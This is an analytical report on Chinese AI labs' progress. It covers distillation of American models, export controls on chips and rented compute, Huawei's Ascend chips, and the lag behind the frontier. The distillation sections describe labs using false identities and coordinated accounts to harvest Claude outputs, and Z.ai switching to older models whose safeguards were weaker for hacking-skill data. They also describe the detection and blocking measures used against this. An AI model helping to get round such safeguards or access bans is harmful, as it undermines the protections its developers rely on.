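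The ministry is right that distillation is common. Leading labs distil their own large models into cheaper ones, xAI reportedly trained on Claude's answers, and Thinking Machines Lab used answers from Kimi, whose parameters Moonshot publishes for others to use. But this does not answer Anthropic's accusation that Chinese labs used false identities to get around a ban.

Moonshot said that K3's gains came from its architecture. Anthropic's account could also be true, because a better architecture mainly makes pretraining more efficient, while copied answers mainly help with post-training. But by Moonshot's own numbers, architecture was only part of the gain, since K3 also had several times K2's pretraining compute.

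### How much Chinese progress distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it said that distillation had produced large gains in programming, tool use and reasoning in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected, but it didn't publish the size of those gains. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls, which are harder to defend when Chinese labs progress rapidly, unless copying explains that progress.

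The labs' behaviour suggests they find Claude's output valuable. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Drawing on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. Those papers show how widespread the practice is, but not how much worse the models would be without it.

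Lambert thinks distillation helps but isn't crucial. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter for V4. Anthropic later counted 80 times as many in just two weeks, which weakens his argument when applied to newer models. V4 came out in April, before those two weeks, but DeepSeek could have used the answers for V4.1-Flash in September.

Lambert's argument about timing has held up better. In *How distillation is used today*, written after K3 appeared, he argues that Claude Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to train K3 on its outputs. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only 7 days before. Moonshot could have used outputs from older Claude models, but users rated K3's web pages above Fable 5's, which would be unlikely if K3 merely imitated an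 older Claude.

Lambert also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open models have repeatedly found that a smaller model teaches better, and that some teachers make the student worse. Turning a million good answers into a model like K3 still takes a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. Lambert expects copied answers to matter less as that process grows, although they remain useful when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics.

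Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet every open-weight model Alibaba had released by late October ranked below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This comparison is crude, because the counts are incomplete and the companies used the answers differently, but it would still be surprising if copying were the main source of the models' capabilities.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. At the yearly growth rates of the earlier worked example (2.4 for the leader's spending, 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms), a follower whose budget stays a fixed share of the leader's, and that loses a compute saving of *s*, falls behind by a further:

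ln *s* ÷ ln(2.4 × 1.3 × 3) years

If distillation had cut the follower's costs threefold, losing it would add about six months to the delay. The added delay would be about five weeks if distillation had made compute 1.25 times as productive. With tenfold algorithmic progress, these figures would fall to four months and three weeks respectively. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving fits the longer delays, but it relies heavily on small students learning from much stronger teachers. A lab whose own model is already near the frontier has less to learn, so the added delay in general ability is probably closer to the shorter estimates. It may be longer in programming and tool use, which the campaigns targeted.

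Lambert and Beren have a stake in this debate, since both build models and use synthetic data. But their explanation, that a teacher model helps a student get started and the student's own practice adds a great deal, can be tested by outsiders, and the published experiments are mostly consistent with it. The White House claimed in April that secretly distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and its skill in cybersecurity.

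### Blocking access, and the delay to GLM-5.5

Anthropic looks for accounts that act together and for requests that look like attempts to collect training data. It bans such accounts, can require proof of identity, and shares what it learns with other labs and the authorities. Claude also shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *The Distillation Game* found that training on summaries helped a student model less than training on full reasoning, but still noticeably, so this measure only reduces the value of copying.

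Government action has so far consisted mostly of warnings and coordination. The White House memo of 23 April promised that the government would give American companies information about campaigns and help them work together, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. Officials were also exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs. Lambert supports stopping the abuse of American services, but warns in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the phrase "distillation attacks" could turn policy against a technique that academics and ordinary businesses need.

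Safeguards have had some effect. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up collecting hacking skills from Fable 5 after the model's protections spoiled the results, then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because their protections were weaker. A lab that blocks copying shifts some of it to competitors' models, so the measures work best if all the leading labs adopt them.

In November 2026 Reuters reported that better safeguards were part of the reason for a delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. This is the most direct evidence that blocking can slow a Chinese lab down. It is also evidence that copying still matters, at least for Z.ai. But large models are often late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

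Z.ai still released a new model, GLM-5.4, the same month, even though GLM-5.5 was delayed. It may have relied on its own reinforcement learning, as it did for most of the improvement in GLM-5.3, or on answers it had collected before the safeguards improved. If it used old answers, the full effect of the blocking will show only in later models. Either way, better safeguards seem to have delayed Z.ai's progress but not stopped it.

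Chinese labs could probably also recover from a complete cutoff. Beren notes that American labs pay human experts to write out their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Chinese labs copy models mainly because it is far cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that independent labs would suffer most, since large technology companies have data from their own products. Independent labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai would have to spend more on data while also trying to buy chips.

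The surest protection is to keep a model away from the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers. Rivals can distil only the models they can access, so the more a leading lab withholds, the older the models they have to learn from. But the lab also gives up the revenue from a wider release.

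## American chip controls and the November 2026 rule on rented compute

Since October 2022, American export controls have limited the chips Chinese labs can use to train models. The labs still came within months of the frontier, partly because each version of the controls left them a legal way to get compute. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted one of the most important of these, renting American chips in other countries.

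### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which kept the speed but had slower links. They were legal to sell to China for a year, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, closed this gap a year later. It kept the licence requirements of 2022 and added more chips and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The new test ignored the links and relied mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

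TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit for data-centre chips was 4,800, with a lower one for small, dense chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, or 15% of an H100's. But the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100, and the speed of generating text depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore well suited to serving customers and to generating the attempts that models make in reinforcement learning. H100-equivalents understate its value because they count only peak arithmetic speed.

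In December 2024 BIS extended the controls on chipmaking equipment, as Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The US government reversed the ban in July and agreed in August to issue licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October.

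The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, became available on similar terms. Since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell it to China case by case, instead of rejecting nearly all of them. The main conditions, according to the law firm Pillsbury, are that shipments to China may not exceed half of the manufacturer's sales of the same product for use in the United States, that an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and that the buyer must keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The government takes 25% of the sales, according to Loveless in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. It collects this through a tariff introduced at the same time, which applies because the chips enter the United States for testing.

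Chinese customs officers at first held up H200 shipments, but the government later approved some purchases. In late February Nvidia told investors it had licences for small amounts but no revenue from them yet. Permitted H200s are therefore unlikely to explain much of the progress Chinese labs had made by spring 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast, remain off limits.

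### How Chinese labs got their compute

Chinese labs have used chips they bought before a rule changed, weaker chips made for the Chinese market, smuggled chips and chips in other countries. The estimates below come from different years and methods. The conversions use peak speed for the A800 and H20, 1.1 to 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the power figure, and $35,000 per chip for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore.

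| Source of compute | Estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | About 100,000 A800s that four Chinese companies ordered for delivery in 2023 | 30,000 |
| Permitted chips | About 1 million H20s sold in 2024 | 150,000 |
| Smuggling in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, most likely about 140,000 | About 140,000 if most were H100s |
| Restricted chips that ended up in China, all years | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 to 1.4 million |
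| Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed | $7 billion to $12 billion | 200,000 to 340,000 |

The Financial Times reported the A800 orders, and SemiAnalysis estimated the H20 sales. The 2024 smuggling estimate is from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The gigawatt figure is from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis. It is much higher than the 2024 estimate, partly because it covers more years and newer chips. If it counts only the chips' power, without cooling and other equipment, it represents even more compute.

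Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a third country, which claims to be the final user and then passes them on. American officials suspect Megaspeed of this. Singapore's government has investigated the company over "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But Megaspeed also rents out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, so some of its purchases may have stayed there. Reports of their value range from more than $7 billion of sales, in a headline in The Information, to $12 billion in deals, in reports cited by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

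BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity over a network is not exporting anything, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore legally rent the newest Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train its models, even though American law barred it from buying them. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips there. Nobody has published a reliable total for all such rentals.

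Together, the stockpile, the H20s and the restricted chips suggest that China has roughly 1 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. This total leaves out H800s, H20s sold in 2025 and Chinese-made chips. It could be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because most of it comes from the SemiAnalysis figure, which is hard to check. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters gave China a bigger share, about 15% of the computing power, against 75% for the United States. But those data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and they included Chinese-made chips.

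### Who needs a licence now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented on it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's announcement. Its main provision requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, so they include a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary.

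Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share work and copy data as a single system. The provision applies wherever the data centre is and covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence once it starts renting them to a Chinese lab above the threshold.

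Under a separate provision, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

There are two main exemptions. The first lets companies with American headquarters receive chips in the five countries without a licence, provided that the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It doesn't extend to the data-centre provision, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still can't freely rent a large cluster to a Chinese lab. The second is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. It matters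 most to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. They could use the same chips to train language models, and BIS will find it hard to check from outside which they are doing.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it applies to Blackwell sales, so how strict the rule is will depend partly on politics. BIS issued the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026.

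### What starts when

The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, but ABC News reported that it had taken effect immediately when the text became public on 16 November. In the text, the 90 days apply to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Johnson wrote instead that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

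| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirements begin for new shipments to the five countries and to data centres that serve Chinese customers above the threshold |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing providers must have a licence or stop serving these customers above the threshold |

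The dates in December and February are from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), and they match the 30-day and 90-day periods that Morrison Foerster describes.

A provider that carries on after February without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That could end the business of a cloud company that depends on getting each new generation of Nvidia chips, but it is less of a threat to one that plans to keep its existing chips until they wear out. BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", and they give cautious providers another reason to drop Chinese customers before the deadline.

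### How many chips the threshold allows

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, a common Blackwell chip. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the limit.

The table compares the threshold with the number of H100s needed to finish each of several training runs in 90 days. The Grok 4 number is based on Epoch AI's estimate of chip-hours. The others are calculated assuming that each chip works as fast as DeepSeek's did on V3. The figures for Kimi K3 use the earlier estimate of its pretraining compute.

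| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, pretraining | 1,200 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, pretraining | 3,600–7,700 | 5–10 |
| A successor with five times K3's pretraining compute | 18,000–39,000 | 24–51 |
| Grok 4, full run | 114,000 | 150 |

Pretraining K3 on 760 H100s would take 14 to 30 months, and the model would be out of date by then. The threshold therefore does what BIS wanted at today's scale, but a patient lab could still train a model like V3 in about five months without exceeding it.

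Other kinds of work fit under the limit more easily. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run K3, so a data centre could hold 11 such groups of H100s without a licence. A lab might also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It couldn't pretrain one model across them, but it could serve customers or generate synthetic data. It is unclear whether BIS would treat those sites as linked if a single lab coordinated the work. Morrison Foerster expects how sites are added together to be a key issue in the public comments.

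Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, that they would get no chips if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. Nvidia also told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of SemiAnalysis' findings. If these refusals last, Chinese labs may struggle to rent even the 760 H100s that the rule allows.

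SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December. If all of that money was for renting chips at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, it would have covered about 240,000 of them for three years. That is large compared with China's total, although some of the delayed deals may go ahead once the companies have licences.

### Moonshot and the delay to Kimi K4

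Moonshot is especially exposed because it relies on overseas providers for its compute. It estimates that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would be due around January 2027, but a gap of twelve months or more would delay it to July 2027 or later.

A lab that lost half its chips and kept its plans would expect its release interval to roughly double, because the same training run would take twice as long. Moonshot's distance from the frontier would grow by less than the interval. Its newest major model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. The growth rates in the earlier worked example give a similar answer. A follower that permanently loses half its compute falls about four months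 further behind if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about two and a half months if they improve tenfold.

The 90-day period is long enough for Moonshot to complete one more pretraining run of K3's size on 3,600 to 7,700 H100s, if it already had a cluster that large when the rule took effect. A successor with five times K3's compute would need far more chips to finish in that time. Moonshot could also improve K3 with more post-training, as it did for K3.1 Pro.

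Moonshot has also been looking for compute in Europe. None of the five countries that now face extra conditions is in Europe, so European data centres can still import Nvidia's chips to serve other customers. But a European provider, like a Malaysian one, needs a licence to rent Moonshot more than the threshold amount of compute. European data centres will help Moonshot only if BIS grants such licences, Moonshot can use many small sites, or providers don't know or don't ask who their customer really is. The last option would be risky for providers, because BIS expects them to check who owns and controls their customers.

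SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs could also train inside China and serve customers from abroad. That would fit within the threshold, but training would take up chips in China that now serve Chinese customers, and chips there are already scarce.

### Late effects, efficiency and domestic chips

Critics of the controls point out that after four years, Chinese labs are only months behind the frontier, using methods such as DeepSeek's compressed attention that a shortage of chips encouraged them to develop. They argue that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient, gave China's chipmakers a protected market and cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales.

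Supporters reply that the controls take years to work. A chip lasts several years, so a lab can train on old stock long after a ban. The H800 was legal until late 2023, the H20 until April 2025 and large overseas rentals until November 2026. DeepSeek's success with V3 is weak evidence of whether a chip ban would work, because DeepSeek bought its H800s before any ban applied to them. If SemiAnalysis is right that over a gigawatt of restricted chips reached China, even K3 is mostly evidence about controls that failed to keep chips out.

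If the supply really does stop, the arithmetic favours the supporters. A lab that got no new chips would progress only through better algorithms, which might improve threefold a year. The leaders have the same algorithms, and in the worked example they also gain a factor of 2.4 a year from spending and 1.3 from hardware. The lab would then fall another six months behind each year, or four months if algorithms improved tenfold a year. In the first year this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay, but after three years the lab would have fallen at least another year behind.

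Greater efficiency is unlikely to offset a compute shortage for long. A lab with half its rivals' compute has to be twice as efficient to keep up with them, and has to keep finding methods they don't have.

The weak point in the supporters' case is the assumption that supply will stop. American policy on the H20 changed direction within three months in 2025, and BIS could grant enough licences to weaken the new rule. Smuggling, which was already illegal, will become more profitable when legal rentals end. ABC News reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed tracking AI chips. Neither measure is law, but either would make the policy harder to reverse or evade.

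The argument about domestic chips is stronger than the one about efficiency. China was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, but its technology companies preferred Nvidia when they could get it. The government's reluctance to let them buy permitted H20s and H200s suggests that it is willing to accept a shortage now to build that industry. The new rule also favors domestic chips by taking away the best alternative to them. If Huawei and others can make enough chips, the controls will have delayed Chinese labs by a few years at most. If they can't, the gap in compute will keep growing, and the full effect will reach Chinese models only from 2027.

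## Huawei's chips as a substitute

Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips, the Ascend series. Chinese labs already use them widely to run models for customers, but training models on them is harder. In September 2026, leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A lab could probably train a model of Kimi K3's size on Ascend chips, but Huawei cannot make enough of them for Chinese labs to keep up with the growth of American compute.

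### What training demands of hardware

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need fast links as well as high computing speed. A lab with slower chips needs more of them, which increases the amount of data they have to exchange. Each chip's memory must also supply data fast enough to keep the chip busy.

More chips also mean more failures. Meta's Llama 3.1 training run stopped about every three hours, and with four times as many equally reliable chips it would have stopped about every 45 minutes.

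Software determines how much of a chip's speed a lab can use. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. The leading labs have spent years finding bugs in CUDA, Nvidia's software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. Huawei has published much of CANN's code so outsiders can improve it, and its newest chips support the programming model that CUDA uses.

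### Ascend and Nvidia compared

The Ascend 950DT is the training version of Huawei's current chip. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and the last two rows are in terabytes per second.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | End of 2026 | 2022 | 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
| 8-bit speed | 1,000 | 1,979 | 4,500 | About 17,000 |
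| 4-bit speed | 2,000 | – | 13,500 | 35,000 |
| Memory speed | 4 | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| Link to other chips, one way | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Huawei's 950DT has half the 8-bit speed of a chip that Nvidia first shipped four years earlier. Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used to train V3. Epoch AI puts the B300 almost seven times ahead, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which labs use mainly for serving models to users. Huawei is much closer to Nvidia on memory and on the links between chips.

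Huawei's chips may also fall further short of Nvidia's in use than on paper. The 950DT's predecessor, the 910C, has 79% of an H100's 16-bit speed on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations).

Huawei has brought its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by nine months to the first quarter of 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). It should be twice as fast as the 950DT, which would cut the lead of Nvidia's Rubin from about 17-fold to about 9-fold. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

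Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the older 910Cs and can perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180,000 trillion for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. But it draws nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware, so each calculation takes more than twice as much electricity.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, claimed in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that it will have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack, though it uses 114 times as many chips.

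The comparison also leaves out that Nvidia's customers join many racks together. Inside an Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to every other at full speed, but data leaving the rack travels at a ninth of that speed. Huawei extends its fast network to thousands of chips, although distant chips share links and may slow each other down. This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which send many very small messages. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the whole system performs under heavier traffic.

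### Lithography, yields and memory

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, therefore prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Rubin fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030.

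The second limit is yield, the share of dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, large dies fail far more often:

yield = e<sup>−defects per mm² × area in mm²</sup>

SMIC's yields are secret, so Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect density, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 18% of 665 mm² dies. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Huawei probably made the dies smaller to raise yields, accepting a chip that is slower than its predecessor at 16-bit arithmetic.

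Huawei would have enough processors even with poor yields. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If Huawei got 20,000 of them and only 10% of the dies worked, it could make about 1.7 million Ascend 950s a year, more than Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026. However, Huawei has to share SMIC's capacity with other chip designers, including Cambricon, which aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

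The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much of it depends on other sources of HBM. The last column is calculated from each chip's peak speed.

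| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, more plentiful memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of this compute is in the 950PR, which Huawei designed for recommendation systems and for reading customers' prompts. Only about a seventh is in training chips with Chinese-made HBM. The early release of the 960DT won't help much, because by Huawei's specifications it has twice the speed of the 950DT but also twice the memory, so the same amount of compute still needs as much memory.

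Forecasts differ mainly in how many chips they assume. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report on Huawei's own plan. Most of the figures below are converted from chip counts.

| Forecast, in H100-equivalents | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg | 240,000 | Up to 580,000 | – |
| McGuire, central case | 320,000 | 650,000 | 1.0 million |
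| McGuire, high case | 630,000 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | Up to 630,000 | 880,000 | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | – | 120,000 | Less than 1 million |

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was lower still, at 200,000 chips, or about 160,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the disagreement may be about which chips count as Chinese, since Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for it despite the controls, according to The Decoder. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, so he has a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but his high case for 2026 is well above Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, far more than any of these forecasts for Huawei.

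### What labs have trained on Ascend

More than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, and judged the model comparable to DeepSeek's R1. In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, which the company said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. These runs show that Ascend chips can train a large model from start to finish, but neither model was near the frontier.

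After R1's success, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists complaints about unstable chips, slow links and weak software. The attempt predates Huawei's 950, whose links are 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's, so it is weaker evidence about today's hardware than about Huawei's software and reliability, which are still unproven.

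It is unclear how much of V4's training DeepSeek did on Ascend. The company tested its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). Huawei says V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to train V4, according to *Part 2* from the newsletter aiproem. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips in China.

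A group that includes Huawei later post-trained V4-Pro, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This is real progress in software, but post-training starts from a model that already works, and a cluster of about 1,000 chips avoids most of the problems that appear with tens of thousands.

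A rough calculation suggests chip supply wouldn't prevent a larger attempt. Pretraining Kimi K3 in 90 days would take an estimated 3,600 to 7,700 H100s. The 950DT has half an H100's speed, and if weak software also halved its utilisation, the job would need about 14,000 to 31,000 950DTs, at most a tenth of the estimated 2026 output. A successor with five times K3's pretraining compute would need 72,000 to 154,000. A large company could collect that many, but one run would require up to half of a year's production, not counting experiments.

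### Serving customers on Chinese chips

Serving is easier to move to Chinese chips because a lab can run a finished model on a few dozen of them, and if one group of chips fails, the others keep running. Serving also depends more on memory speed, where Huawei is less far behind. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which would give both chips the same memory speed per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, and if Epoch AI's figure predates that increase, Nvidia's chip is better value on this measure too.

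When DeepSeek released V4, chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers could run it immediately. TrendForce notes that chips other than Nvidia's had typically taken months to support a new model. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would provide as much computing power as about 80,000 Nvidia H100s.

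Chinese chips help with training even when no lab trains on them, because serving customers on Huawei's Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips for research. But once a lab has moved all its customers to Chinese chips, it has no more Nvidia chips to free.

The Chinese government has pushed companies to buy domestic chips. It asked them to justify orders of Nvidia's H20, according to SemiWiki, and Tom's Hardware reports pressure for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. Xu says Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). More government pressure would do little for now, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. The company has put off selling the chips abroad, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

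### Electricity and the output China would need

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it has enough power to run inefficient chips. If Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese designers together might make 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Running these at the CloudMatrix's efficiency would take about 2 gigawatts, or 0.2% of China's electricity. Cheap power lowers the cost of running these chips but doesn't help Huawei make more of them.

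The number of Huawei chips China needs depends on how much computing power it wants to replace. The cloud deals that suppliers had delayed or cancelled by early December would have paid for about 240,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing those would take 475,000 Ascend 950DTs if the chip meets its specifications, or about 625,000 if it falls as far short of them as the 910C did. The lower number is one and a half times the estimated 2026 output. Huawei might make the higher number in 2027 if CXMT expands as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, although other customers already want those chips.

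To keep pace with the rest of the world, China would need far more chips than Huawei is expected to make. China had perhaps 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, counting its Nvidia chips and three years of Ascend production. The world's AI compute has been roughly tripling each year, and to match that growth China would have to add about 6 million in 2027, three to six times what McGuire expects Huawei to make. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia made in 2026.

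Imports could add compute much sooner. McGuire calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling and American export licences could therefore have a greater effect than anything Huawei does on how much compute Chinese labs have in 2027.

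## How far behind the followers are, and whether the distance is growing

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the frontier in July 2026 range from about six weeks to six months, mainly because analysts chose different tests and counted from different dates. It is harder to tell whether the lag is growing, because the usual measure responds slowly when the leaders speed up and the leading labs use models that outsiders cannot test.

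### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and analysts can calculate it from past results. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. It is a forecast, and when the leaders speed up, it grows much sooner than the backward-looking lag does.

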